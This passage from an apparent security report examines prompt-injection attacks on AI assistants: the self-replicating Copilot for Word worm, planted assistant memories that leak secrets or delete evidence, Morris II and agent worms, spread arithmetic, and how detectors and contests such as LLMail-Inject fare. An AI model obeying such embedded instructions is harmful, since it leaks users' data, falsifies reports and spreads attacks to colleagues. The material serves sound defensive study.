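| 10 April | Microsoft opens a second case |
| 8 June | Måløy postpones publication to 15 July at Microsoft's request |
| 14 July | Microsoft upgrades the underlying model to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
| 15 July | Måløy reproduces the attack, including the self-replication, with the still newer GPT-5.6 |
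| 28 July | Måløy publishes his account, 144 days after the first report |

TechRadar reports that Måløy voluntarily offered Microsoft the last two weeks to try another fix. The attack still worked on the day of publication.

jmason.ie's *AI Worming through Word* (2026) quotes Måløy as saying that each fix blocked the versions he had reported, so he had to alter the text to succeed again. But he got past the second fix with little trouble, even though one might have expected a better model to resist more. He had spent months studying Copilot by then, so his speed doesn't show how long a newcomer would need.

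Blocking one version is more useful against a self-replicating instruction than against a single malicious file. Copies of the same original normally share its wording, so a fix that stops Copilot from obeying that wording makes them all harmless at once. The attacker then has to plant a new version. The protection works only if Microsoft first learns of the wording and then keeps blocking it in later versions of Copilot.

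Måløy described the mechanism but withheld the wording. He argues that silence would not have protected organizations, since they can't reduce a risk they don't know about. Without the wording, though, outsiders can't check his results. Microsoft confirmed the original behaviour, but Topfer points out that Måløy is the only source for the claim that altered versions still work on newer models. His record makes the claim credible, since Microsoft opened a second case the day after he reported getting past the first fix.

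### Whether the flaw can be fixed

Måløy thinks that the flaw comes from the architecture of language models and that no single patch can remove it. A model has to read a document before it can judge whether the document is an attack, and by then the attacker's text is already influencing the judgment. TechRadar quotes him as saying that "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection." A second model that checks the first has the same weakness. According to iTnews, he also argues that putting a detector in front of the model only moves the problem to the detector, because recognizing a sophisticated attack takes roughly as much ability as the model has.

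Malwarebytes' *Hidden prompt turns Microsoft Copilot into an AI worm* (2026) takes the same view and warns that attacks of this kind may never be fixed. CyberInsider (2026) notes that Microsoft fixed the problems in the first two parts of Måløy's series, including the Outlook flaw CVE-2026-55145. The Outlook fix isolates text from external senders. It would be hard to apply to Word because, although the original document may come from outside, the next document to carry the instructions is a colleague's genuine report.

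Microsoft told The Register, in a statement that TechRadar reprints, that it has "addressed the findings reported by the researcher". It says its safeguards block malicious instructions at several points and help keep Copilot to the user's request. It says it is continuously strengthening them, but gives no date for a complete fix.

Microsoft's and Måløy's statements are both accurate if "the findings" are the versions he submitted and the flaw is Copilot's general tendency to follow instructions in source documents. Microsoft also accepts much of his premise elsewhere. The Next Web quotes a Microsoft statement from June that "prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary", and Topfer cites guidance in which Microsoft tells developers to assume that indirect prompt injection will happen and that some attacks will succeed.

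Måløy's argument is strongest against defences that rely on a language model to recognize an attack. It is weaker against checks that don't require a model to interpret the attacker's text. An ordinary program can compare the text a page displays with the text extracted from it, and a fixed rule could stop Copilot from writing text that its user can't see. These measures would have exposed the hidden instruction in his demonstration, but not one written in plain view, and they would not remove the underlying weakness.

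Layered defences can also contain a worm without being perfect, as long as they keep *R* below 1. If people reuse a typical report in four Copilot tasks, the instruction dies out once Copilot copies it less than a quarter of the time. But a single successful attack can falsify an important report, so a copying rate low enough to stop the spread may still be too high for a finance department. Microsoft has not published a copying rate for Copilot, so outsiders can't judge whether its safeguards meet either standard.

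The advice to customers is less convincing than either argument. Microsoft tells them to be cautious with content from unknown sources, but after the first step the source is a known colleague. Måløy recommends reviewing any attached document before using it with Copilot, and Copilot's output before sharing it. An ordinary read-through can catch wrong figures but not invisible text, and nobody can review an attachment in advance if Copilot finds the file by itself. The Next Web remarks that checking everything the assistant touches is close to doing the work yourself. Topfer adds that Microsoft's description of Copilot for users, updated on 9 July, warns about inaccurate answers, but that its section on limitations doesn't mention that a source document might contain instructions.

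Måløy also proposes that documents written with AI carry a record of their sources and the model's edits. This would help an organization find the affected files after an attack, though it would not prevent one. Malwarebytes says the spread can be hard to trace without such a record because legitimate users create and edit all of the documents.

When the attack was disclosed, there were no reports of its use against a real organization, so it is graded *demonstrated on a commercial product*. Topfer found no independent reproduction by 3 August and no CVE number for the flaw. On 17 August, jmason.ie was still quoting Måløy's July statement that the attack worked, and no later fix or retest appears to be public. It is also not known whether other office assistants would copy instructions in the same way. Topfer notes that Zenity used hidden text in a document to attack ChatGPT in August 2025,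 but describes no self-replication. Topfer recommends treating Microsoft's other Copilot features as "untested rather than cleared".

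## How instructions persist in memory and spread between accounts

An embedded instruction can outlive the email or file that delivered it if the assistant saves a copy elsewhere. The Copilot for Word worm saved itself in new documents. An instruction can also end up in the assistant's memory or in a start-up file that some AI agents load at the beginning of every session. Deleting the original email then leaves the copy in place, and the instruction is already in the model's input when the next conversation starts.

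An instruction in a supplier's email footer can take effect only when a user's question leads the assistant to a message that contains it. If the assistant has saved the instruction as a memory, the question can be about anything. *The Promptware Kill Chain* calls this retrieval-independent persistence and says it "guarantees" reactivation, but it guarantees only that the model will receive the instruction again, and the model may still ignore it.

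### Assistant memory

Assistants save memories so that users don't have to repeat themselves. An entry might record someone's job, a current project or a preference for short answers. Microsoft added long-term memory to Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025 and switched it on by default. The model that reads other people's files also selects what to save.

Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, demonstrated the danger using a group of flaws that Microsoft listed as CVE-2026-24299. In one demonstration, a user uploaded what looked like a biography of Albert Einstein and asked Copilot for a summary. The summary looked normal and ended by asking whether it had been helpful. When the user answered, Copilot saved the attacker's instruction as a memory. When the user mentioned a secret in a later conversation, Copilot sent it to an outside server.

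In another demonstration, a planted memory made Copilot answer English questions in Mandarin. A line of small print under the user's message showed that Copilot had saved something. Rehberger also made Copilot delete memories, which an attacker could do to hide evidence of the attack.

Microsoft reported fixing the memory flaws in December 2025 and the data leak in March 2026. Rehberger thinks the memory fix probably consisted of more training and filtering of incoming content. He doesn't say whether it also removed malicious memories Copilot had already saved. An organization shouldn't assume it did, since he describes the compromise as lasting until someone cleans the memory by hand.

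Håkon Måløy reported a similar problem in June 2026, a month before he published the Word worm. iTnews reports that a malicious web page could make the "Summarise with Copilot" feature save an unwanted memory, which persisted across the user's web and work sessions until the user deleted it. A page an employee read while browsing could therefore have influenced later answers about the company's business. CyberInsider's *Microsoft Copilot for Word vulnerable to self propagating worm like attack* reports that Microsoft's later mitigations resolved the issue.

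The usual response to a hacked account locks the intruder out but doesn't remove a planted memory. PointGuard AI's *CoSnitch Makes Copilot Leak Data and Remember Attackers (CVE-2026-24301)* describes a flaw in Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Copilot. The flaw became public in August 2026, after Microsoft had fixed it. Planted memories reportedly survived password changes, the ending of all open sessions and the re-enrolment of devices, so the attacker didn't need further access to the account.

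All of these cases are graded *demonstrated on a commercial product*, and none comes with a success rate. *MemHarmBench* (2026), a laboratory benchmark, measures how often agents act on what they have saved. Across the four configurations tested, the agent adopted the attacker's goal in an average of 56% of eligible tests while completing its assigned task and doing nothing that the evaluation judged abnormal. Because the percentage covers only eligible tests, it isn't the probability that a malicious page will succeed from start to finish.

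In the benchmark, agents also kept and followed an instruction more often if it was relevant to their task. An instruction to favour one supplier would probably last longer in a purchasing assistant than an instruction about the weather. Agents followed a saved instruction less often when there were cues that it didn't apply to the current situation, but some still followed it. In an image-based version of the test, agents adopted the instruction even after the researchers had removed the original page.

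Deleting a memory may not be enough if its source remains. In *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), researchers deleted a travel itinerary from an agent's memory and confirmed that it was gone from the database. After the agent sat idle for 11 minutes, an itinerary entry reappeared. The original content and the conversation history were still available, so the agent could extract the information again. This happened in all four configurations. The itinerary was harmless, but a malicious entry could presumably return in the same way. Someone who finds one should also delete its source and the conversation.

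Organizations have also had trouble seeing when a memory changed. Rehberger complained that, as of April 2026, Microsoft's documentation said the audit log did not record memory changes. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (22 June 2026) says that Microsoft 365 Copilot now records each update in that log, and that security staff can combine these records with their other data. Microsoft wants them to be able to trace a memory back to its source content and forward to the answers it influenced.

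### Memory prompts from ordinary businesses

The best evidence of attempts outside the laboratory comes from Microsoft, which reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. It found 50 different prompts designed to alter an assistant's memory, from 31 companies that used "Summarize with AI" buttons to promote themselves. The companies belonged to 14 industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products.

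Clicking such a button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. A few prompts also contained whole passages of advertising for the assistant to save. Free tools generate the links, and their makers advertise them as a way to appear more often in AI answers.

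Unlike in the other attacks, the text arrives as if the user had typed it, so marking or isolating outside content won't help. A better defence is for the assistant to ask before saving anything, at least when the user hasn't clearly requested it. Rehberger recommends the same rule for memories that come from documents.

The resulting harm may be hard to notice. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a finance director clicks such a button and, weeks later, asks the assistant to compare cloud suppliers. The assistant strongly recommends the company it was told to remember. The director would have noticed a reply in Mandarin at once, but this recommendation looks like the result of research.

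Microsoft counted attempts, but doesn't report how many people clicked the links or how many assistants saved the text. It says effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Copilot. The count also leaves out buttons on websites that nobody linked to in an email. Even with these limits, attempts to plant memories qualify as *seen in real attacks*, although "attack" is a strong word for some of this advertising.

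### Morris II

A memory affects one person's account, so to reach other people an instruction has to get into something they share, such as an email. Morris II, named after the 1988 internet worm, was the first experiment to show an instruction copying itself from one email assistant to the next. Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* reproduces the summary of the paper's original version from March 2024, which tested the worm on Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA, using both text and images.

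A revised paper, *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024), concentrated on text and used newer models, mainly Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, though these are also old now. The researchers built their own email assistant and filled it with real messages from the public archive of the energy company Enron. They created mailboxes for 20 randomly chosen employees, each with 50 received and 50 sent messages, and added the malicious email to each mailbox.

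When an employee needed a draft, the assistant searched the mailbox for related messages and passed them to the model. If the malicious email was among them, it instructed the model to copy private details from the other messages into the draft, along with the instruction itself. The next employee's assistant would store the resulting email, and the process could repeat.

How often the assistant retrieved the malicious email depended heavily on the harmless text at its beginning. When the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox, it included the email 77.1% of the time with one opening and only 19.5% of the time with another. The software that measured similarity between messages also made a large difference.

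The researchers then measured the whole process in 3,000 runs, divided equally between replies, expanded drafts and new emails written from a subject line. With 20 messages in the model's input, retrieval, copying and the leak all succeeded in about 20% of replies and expanded drafts, and less often in emails written from a subject line. At 20%, the instruction would reach a new mailbox about once in every five emails.

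In a separate test, the researchers tracked the instruction through a chain of 20 employees, arranged in 50 random orders. They assumed the instruction would be retrieved and measured only whether the model copied it and leaked data. The success rate stayed above 90% until the 11th step, then declined to between 40% and 80% by the 20th, depending on how many messages the model received. In a comparison of models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained at about 100%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64% by the 20th step.

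These rates are high given how many times the instruction had to be copied. If a chain still works 90% of the time after 11 steps, the average failure rate per step is less than 1%. So a model that received the instruction almost always copied it, and most of the failures in the earlier test were probably retrieval failures. The scoring was also strict, counting a copy only if it was identical to the original.

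The simulation made spread easier in two ways. First, each mailbox held only 101 messages, so 20 messages were about a fifth of the mailbox. In a mailbox of 20,000, the malicious email would compete with far more messages. Second, the researchers treated every draft as a sent email. The copied instruction and the leaked details were both visible in the draft, and the details would have stayed visible even if the instruction had been hidden. Many people would have noticed this text before pressing Send.

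The leaked details would also have been of limited use to an attacker. The model controlled the text of the email but not its recipient, so the private details went to whomever the employee was writing to. Some of the details were false. When the model was asked to collect email addresses, 26% of the addresses it returned were wrong when its input contained ten messages, and 37% were wrong when it contained 100.

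*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), the final conference version, renames the worm RAGworm and reports that each affected assistant compromises 20 new ones within one to three days. If one email in five succeeds, that takes about 100 emails, and each successful one must reach a mailbox that isn't yet affected. Most office workers write repeatedly to the same colleagues, so the true number would probably be lower.

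Morris II is graded *demonstrated in a laboratory*. Cohen and colleagues did not test it on existing products, to avoid releasing a working worm.

### ZombieAgent

Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026, describes several attacks on ChatGPT, including one on its memory and one on the user's contacts. In the memory attack, the user shares a malicious file with ChatGPT once, and ChatGPT saves the file's instruction as a memory. From then on, ChatGPT carries out the attacker's task before answering any question, even in a new chat. In Radware's demonstration, the task was to leak sensitive data.

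In the attack on contacts, a malicious email makes ChatGPT collect addresses from the user's inbox and send them to the attacker. The attacker then emails the malicious message to those addresses, according to SecurityWeek. This spreads the attack between accounts, but it isn't self-replication because ChatGPT doesn't copy the instruction. Criminals have stolen address books for the same purpose for decades. Mail filters can stop the spread by blocking the attacker's messages, whereas Morris II's messages would come from real colleagues.

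TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that OpenAI fixed the problem on 16 December, before Radware published its findings. ZombieAgent is therefore another attack *demonstrated on a commercial product*, and the sources cited here report no known victims.

### Start-up files and agent worms

Some AI agents run continuously and keep working files that describe their role, rules and current tasks. The software loads these files into the model's input every time the agent starts. If the agent can edit them, an instruction that it obeys once can become a standing rule.

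*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an instruction could persist and spread between agents on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform with more than 40,000 active installations. The unmodified software ran on an isolated network with five different models. The attacks succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. The instruction stayed in a start-up file, took effect each time the agent restarted, and spread to other agents through shared chat channels. The longest chains reached five steps, and chains broke mainly because models reworded the instruction when passing it on.

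The delivery route also affected how often attacks succeeded, and those that arrived in add-ons from a public marketplace worked 82% of the time. OpenClaw already had a sandbox, a restricted environment for the agent's actions, that stopped the attack completely. However, almost none of the public configurations the researchers examined used the controls that would have worked.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) reports that instructions spread through chains of three agents on each of three open-source platforms. It does not name the platforms because their developers were still working on fixes. One chain also crossed from one platform to another. No human action was needed after the first message because the agents checked their task files on a schedule. An office assistant that waits for a question gives an attacker fewer opportunities. Both models tested, GPT-4o-mini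 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the instructions every time, but stronger models might not.

Zha and Wang then switched off individual permissions. Blocking messaging stopped the instruction from spreading but not from persisting, and blocking file writes did the reverse. Removing both permissions stopped the instruction from doing either, but also prevented the agents from doing their normal work.

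Zha and Wang propose a defence that tracks the attacker's text instead. The software marks any file that contains text from outside, or text that the model wrote after reading something from outside. It does not load a marked file while the model can take risky actions. If the model has to read outside text, such as a new message, the software blocks risky actions afterwards. They prove that no instruction can persist, return and spread under these rules, provided that the software checks every read and never loses a mark.

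The defence reportedly didn't disrupt the agents' legitimate work, but it would be harder to use in an email assistant because its rules count sending a message as risky. An assistant that had read a customer's question could not answer it until a trusted process cleared the text.

*Mind Viruses* (2026) found much more resistance in a study of ideas that spread from agent to agent. The ideas died out unless the message included an explicit instruction to pass them on, and that instruction had to be central to the message. Such a message is fairly easy to recognize, and a warning in the system prompt was enough to counter it. Stronger Claude models resisted even without the warning. The finding covers only messages the researchers were able to generate, so a subtler one might succeed. The contrast with the agent worms suggests that the choice of model can determine whether an instruction spreads.

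### When spread dies out

The calculation for the Word worm combined everything that Copilot did with a document into one copying rate. Splitting that rate in two shows where a defender can intervene. The formula for *R*, the average number of new carriers per carrier, becomes

*R* = *n* × *c* × *s*,

where *n* is the number of times assistants retrieve the carrier, *c* is the fraction of those times that the model obeys the instruction, and *s* is the fraction of obedient runs in which a copy reaches content that another person's assistant can retrieve.

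Suppose assistants retrieve a market analysis 20 times, the model follows its hidden instruction 20% of the time, and half of the copies reach shared content. Then *R* is 20 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 2, and the number of new carriers doubles every round, reaching 32 in the fifth. If employees review drafts more carefully and only 20% of the copies get through, *R* falls to 0.8 and the spread dies out. When *R* is below 1, one planted carrier leads to an average total of 1 ÷ (1 − *R*) carriers, including itself. All the numbers in this example and in the table are invented.

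| Situation | Retrievals (*n*) | Obeyed (*c*) | Copies that reach shared content (*s*) | *R* | Average total from one carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added controls | 20 | 20% | 50% | 2.0 | Keeps growing |
| Assistant searches fewer sources | 8 | 20% | 50% | 0.8 | 5 |
| Model obeys less often | 20 | 8% | 50% | 0.8 | 5 |
| Employees catch more copies | 20 | 20% | 20% | 0.8 | 5 |
| All three factors halved | 10 | 10% | 25% | 0.25 | 1.3 |

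Because the factors multiply, three modest improvements can reduce *R* more than one large one. Halving each factor cuts *R* to an eighth. A defender who changed only the model would have to reduce how often it follows hidden instructions from 20% to 2.5% to get the same result.

An *R* below 1 limits the spread from each carrier but not the number of carriers an attacker plants. At an *R* of 0.8, an attacker who emails 100 employees can still expect about 500 carriers in total. A single carrier can also spread far more than the average. If assistants retrieved one popular onboarding guide 500 times, it would produce 20 new carriers even with the improved review of drafts.

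Persistence in memory makes spread more likely because it raises *n*. If a better model obeys only 1% of the time and half of the copies reach shared content, a document that assistants retrieve 20 times has an *R* of 0.1. A memory that the assistant loads in 250 conversations has an *R* of 1.25, as long as each copy ends up in another person's memory. Like the estimate for repeated footers, this is an upper estimate, because the readings aren't fully independent.

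An organization should also calculate *R* for all its systems together. Suppose each carrier in the sales and finance departments produces 0.5 new carriers in its own department and 0.6 in the other. The spread would die out within either department alone, but across both, each carrier produces 1.1 new ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* works through a similar case with two classes of agents, also with made-up inputs. *R* is below 1 within each class but 1.092 for the two combined. Isolating the agents and limiting what they can save reduces the combined value to 0.381.

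In the Morris II simulation, *s* was effectively 1 because every draft counted as sent, and the other steps together succeeded about once in five emails. If users had caught nine in ten visible copies, the instruction would have needed about 50 emails, instead of five, to reach each new mailbox.

Software can also look for copied instructions. Cohen and colleagues built a check that compares each draft with the emails the model used to write it, because a self-replicating instruction appears in both. In their main test, it caught every copy and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of ordinary drafts. It was less accurate on a different collection of emails, and the researchers did not test it against an attacker who knew how it worked.

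### How often persistence and spread occur together

The Promptware Kill Chain reviews 36 well-known studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Of the 21 from 2025 and 2026, its table lists 12 with some form of persistence and eight with what it calls lateral movement, where the attack reached another agent, application or user. Five had both, about as many as expected by chance. Morris II is the only earlier case with both, which brings the total to six of 36.

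Even six is too high a count of attacks that can spread an instruction between people. Lateral movement includes opening another app on the victim's own phone, which is why the calendar attacks on Gemini count. The review describes only three of the six as self-copying: Morris II, ZombieAgent and AgentHopper, a demonstration that spread between code repositories through AI coding assistants. ZombieAgent arguably isn't self-copying, because Radware presented the memory attack and the spread as separate scenarios, and the attacker sent the next messages.

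That leaves a simulation and a researchers' demonstration. The agent worms of 2026, which came after the review, both persisted and spread, but only on isolated test networks. The promotional prompts that Microsoft counted were aimed at real users, but they were designed only to persist and had no means of reaching another account.

None of these sources documents an instruction that persisted and copied itself from person to person inside a real organization. The review selected prominent cases, mostly researchers' demonstrations, so it can't show how common such attacks are. Real cases could also have gone unnoticed. As late as April 2026, according to Microsoft's documentation, a malicious memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot would have left no audit record.

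## Detecting hidden instructions

An organization can check its mail and files for embedded instructions in three main ways. Software can search for phrases used in earlier attacks, compare what a page displays with the text extracted from it, or run an injection classifier, which judges whether text contains instructions aimed at an AI system. All three miss some attacks and raise some false alarms. Because nearly all files are harmless, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than real detections.

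### Searching for known phrases

A phrase search flags any plain text that contains wording from a list of phrases used in earlier attacks. It is fast, and an administrator can see which phrase triggered a flag. It works best when the same wording recurs, as it did in the web study by Khodayari and colleagues, although their search started from known phrases, which favoured familiar wording.

A search for known phrases misses instructions that are reworded, written in another language or placed inside a picture. Blocking one wording may therefore achieve little, as Microsoft's first fix for the Copilot for Word worm showed.

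A phrase search also flags text that only discusses attacks, like the tutorials and news articles that turned up in the web study. In a company, the security team's mail would probably cause many of the false alarms.

### Comparing the page with the extracted text

In a display comparison, software extracts the text as an assistant would, displays the page as a person would see it, and flags any extracted words that are not visible on the page. The comparison needs the original file or message, because extracted text no longer shows what a reader could see.

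A detector can check whether text is visible by inspecting how the page formats it. Khodayari's team opened web pages in a browser, waited 30 seconds for their scripts to run, found the suspicious text, and checked whether its size, colour or position, or something on top of it, kept people from seeing it. This approach needs a rule for each way of hiding text. Optical character recognition (OCR) doesn't need such rules because it reads the words in an image of the page as displayed.

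The comparison flags hidden text regardless of its meaning, so it catches harmless notes as well as attacks. It also misses any instruction in plain view. It has to use the same extraction software as the assistant to be reliable. Li's ten extractors did not all return the same text from Office files, so a comparison based on one of them could miss a passage that another would pass to the model.

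### Injection classifiers

A classifier usually scores extracted text, and the software flags anything above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Developers train classifiers on many examples, so a classifier can recognize wording that isn't on any list.

Classifiers can miss attacks that read like ordinary correspondence. A request to send someone the sales forecast may be worded the same way whether it is a normal message to an employee or an outsider's attack on the employee's AI assistant. Microsoft already had a classifier in place when EchoLeak got through.

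*CrackedPDFs* measures how well a classifier detects hidden instructions when it receives only the text of a PDF. Meta's PromptGuard caught 25% of the hidden instructions in 973 files. A detector that also used information from the file, such as the position and colour of the text, missed two and raised false alarms on 78 of 1,946 clean files (4%).

The comparison overstates how well the second detector works, because the researchers trained it on PDFs from the same generator as the test files. A text-only model got a perfect score by learning markers that the researchers' software had left in the planted instructions. With one hiding method that was not in its training data, the combined detector scored the altered file higher than the clean version only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

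*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors in front of Qwen3-4B, a small open model that answered questions and summarized documents. The table shows how often attacks succeeded. The last column gives the average quality of the model's work without an attack, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Detector | Instruction in a short passage | Instruction in a government report | False fact, no instruction needed | Instruction rewritten to evade the defence | Quality without an attack |
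|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 85% | 81% | 99% | 0.74 |
| PromptGuard | 24% | 85% | 74% | 92% | 0.66 |
| PIGuard | 15% | 80% | 81% | 79% | 0.72 |
| DataSentinel | 47% | 13% | 44% | 45% | 0.55 |
| Attention Tracker | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0.15 |

PromptGuard and PIGuard worked fairly well on short passages but hardly at all on long reports, where the instruction was a small part of the text. Attention Tracker stopped nearly everything, including so much harmless material that the model became almost useless. The other detectors also let through many false claims, which contain no command to detect.

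### PhantomLint

Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, combines phrase search with display comparison in a free tool for PDFs and web pages. The tool, which dates from August 2025, works as follows:

1. It divides the document into blocks of text.
2. It compares each block with ten typical phrases, using a small language model that recognizes similar meanings as well as identical words. If nothing matches, it moves on to the next block.
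3. For a suspicious block, it finds the smallest area of the page that the block should occupy and makes an image of that area.
4. It runs OCR on the image.
5. It lists the words that are in the block but missing from the OCR result. If they overlap with the suspicious phrase, it reports a hidden instruction.

The small image helps when a page quotes an attack openly in one paragraph and hides a second copy in another. OCR of the whole page would find the visible copy, and the tool could then wrongly conclude that the hidden one was visible too.

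Murray tested the tool on 3,402 documents.

| Documents | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test files with an instruction hidden by one of nine methods | 26 | Found all 26 |
| Real documents with a hidden instruction | 113 | Found all 113 |
| Real documents with a visible instruction | 6 | Flagged none |
| Papers accepted for ICML 2025, a machine learning conference | 3,257 | Flagged three, all false alarms |

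The false-alarm rate is 3 in 3,257, or about 0.092%. OCR misread non-English characters in two of the three flagged papers, and the third contained a passage deliberately set in very small print.

The perfect detection rate is less certain. Murray found most of the 113 documents by searching the web for well-known attack phrases much like those on the tool's list, so they probably resembled the list more, on average, than attacks in general do. The OCR step doesn't depend on the hiding method, but an instruction in unfamiliar words would never reach it.

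Murray chose the conference papers because the organizers had reported hidden instructions in accepted papers, but the tool found none in the published versions. The authors may have removed the instructions before publication, or the tool may have missed some.

On a 2021 laptop, the tool took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper and 44 seconds per document in the set of 119 real documents, many of which were short résumés. That is fast enough for an overnight scan but too slow for an assistant that has to answer immediately. Word files must first be converted to PDF, which could remove text that Word marks as hidden. The tool would then miss that text, but an assistant that reads the original file would still receive it.

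### Ten instructions in a million files

Suppose an organization scans one million files, ten of which contain embedded instructions. The results below assume that PhantomLint finds all ten and has the same false-alarm rate as in Murray's test.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files with an embedded instruction | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Other files | 921 | 999,069 | 999,990 |
| All files | 931 | 999,069 | 1,000,000 |

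About one alarm in 93 is real. If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all takes about 78 hours, or two working weeks. At 68 seconds per file, the scan would take one laptop more than two years, so the organization would have to divide it among many computers.

The share of alarms that are real is

(*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*),

where *b* is the base rate, meaning the fraction of files that contain an instruction, *d* is the fraction of those files that the detector finds, and *f* is its false-alarm rate. In this example *d* is already 1, so better detection can't help. A lower false-alarm rate can.

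The figure of 921 is a rough estimate because it is based on only three false alarms. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 190 to 2,700 false alarms per million files, even if office files trigger them no more often than conference papers do. The detector in *CrackedPDFs*, with its 4% false alarm rate, would produce about 40,000 in the same scan.

The base rate matters just as much. In the study of 196,682 résumés, about 1% contained hidden instructions. A million such résumés would include 10,000 real cases, and PhantomLint would add about 910 false alarms, so 92% of its alarms would be real if it found every case. That could make it very useful to a recruitment department, but it could frustrate someone scanning the whole company's files if hidden instructions are rarer there, because a larger share of the alarms would be false.

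A second check on the flagged files could also help. If it cleared 95% of the false alarms and kept all the real finds, a person would have to review 56 files instead of 931. But it would need to make different mistakes from PhantomLint's. A check based only on wording might flag the same harmless files again, since PhantomLint had already selected them for phrases that resembled an attack.

### Hidden text with ordinary causes

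Flagging all hidden text, regardless of content, would produce far more alarms. In Li's sample, 7% of Word documents contained hidden text. At that rate, a million documents would produce 70,000 alarms.

Email has its own kinds of harmless hidden content. Many newsletters contain a hidden sentence that supplies the preview beside the subject line in the inbox. Some messages include text for screen readers that doesn't appear on the page. Marketing emails often contain invisible tracking markup, which lets the sender see whether someone opened the message. Recipients may dislike being tracked, but the markup isn't an attempt to control their AI assistant.

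Criminals also hide text to evade spam filters rather than to instruct assistants. In text salting, they add harmless hidden text so that suspicious words make up a smaller share of what the filter scans. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million such attacks between April and mid-July. Recipients saw an urgent offer of expiring reward points or gift cards, while the filter also received random stories and notes about everyday projects.

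Filters based on language models can make the same mistake. Barracuda explains that they often process an email's source text without knowing which parts the recipient can see. Generative AI also lets attackers write different filler for every message, so filters can't rely on recognizing earlier versions. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, based on monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025, reports that hidden text can also mislead software that identifies an email's language.

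It is reasonable for a filter to treat these messages as suspicious, but they may contain no instructions. An organization that counted them as attacks on its assistant would greatly overestimate the threat, as it would with the loan emails that used invisible characters.

### Instructions in plain view

A display comparison can't detect instructions in visible boilerplate, such as a supplier's email footer. The footer appears both on the page and in the extracted text, so the comparison finds no difference.

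PhantomLint correctly did not flag the six real documents with visible instructions, because its purpose is to find text that people can't see. This approach is reasonable for a résumé that a recruiter will read, but it offers little protection against an instruction in a confidentiality notice that everyone skips. The same limit applies to instructions in calendar titles, shared file names and forged email threads, which are also in plain view.

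Because footers and templates repeat the same text, defenders can also check them for changes. A company knows what its own footers and templates should contain, so an ordinary program could compare each copy with the approved text and flag any difference. The program could also report when a regular supplier's footer changes. It wouldn't need to recognize an instruction, but a person would still have to distinguish an attack from a harmless edit, such as a new telephone number. The method would miss an instruction that was already there when the company approved the text.

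### The LLMail-Inject contest

These tests mostly used attacks that researchers had written in advance, but a real attacker can study a defence, fail and try again. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest, organized mainly by Microsoft researchers, in which people attacked email defences in this way.

Participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant that ran on either GPT-4o-mini or Microsoft's Phi-3. To succeed, an email had to enter the model's input, escape detection and make the assistant send a specified message to a specified address. On one level, the message also had to include a confidential profit forecast from another email. Participants knew which defences they faced and learned which stage of each attempt had failed, but they couldn't see the assistant's answers or its system prompt. They weren't penalised for failed attempts, and the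 best teams won money.

The contest attracted 839 participants, who made 461,640 attempts. The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025. The organizers then strengthened the defences and ran a second phase in March and April.

The study tested four kinds of defence, separately and together. The text classifier was Microsoft's commercial Prompt Shield. The LLM judge was a separate language model instructed to flag attacks. TaskTracker compared a model's internal state before and after it read the emails, looking for signs that the model had taken on a new task. Spotlighting marked outside text to help the model distinguish it from the user's request, but did not try to detect attacks.

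| Defence | Attacks caught, first phase | Attacks caught, second phase | Teams that beat it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.4% | 42.5% | 60% | 0% |
| TaskTracker, earliest version | 76.1% | 89.6% | 44% | 4% |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 32% | 5% |
| Spotlighting | Not a detector | Not a detector | 53% | Not a detector |
| Combined defences | 99.8% | Not given | 17% | 10% |

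The detection rates come from rerunning the detectors after the contest on emails that made the assistant use its email tool, whether or not it sent the right message. The share of successful teams is for the level that required a leak, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. The false alarms come from 1,000 real messages in the Enron archive.

The judge caught nearly every attack, but about a third of the teams that tried to beat it on that level succeeded, because they could keep trying. Across all levels, successful teams made an average of 506 attempts before they first beat the judge, compared with 159 for TaskTracker and 89 for the classifier. A real attacker would get less feedback, and each failure might alert the victim. However, an attacker who buys the same product could practise on a private copy.

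Fewer than 1% of attempts in the first phase succeeded completely. About 4% of the emails that escaped detection made the assistant use its email tool, compared with 19% of those that a defence detected. Participants who disguised an instruction well enough to pass the detector often made it too weak to influence the assistant.

In the second phase, nobody beat the full set of defences when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini. The organizers had changed several defences at once, so the result doesn't show which change helped most. One addition was a more flexible phrase list, which also blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks.

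The combined detectors also wrongly flagged one in ten ordinary emails, which Abdelnabi and colleagues consider too many for a working product without further adjustment. The classifier raised no false alarms in 1,000 emails, but a true rate of up to about 0.3% could produce the same result, and that would mean up to about 3,000 false alarms in a million emails.

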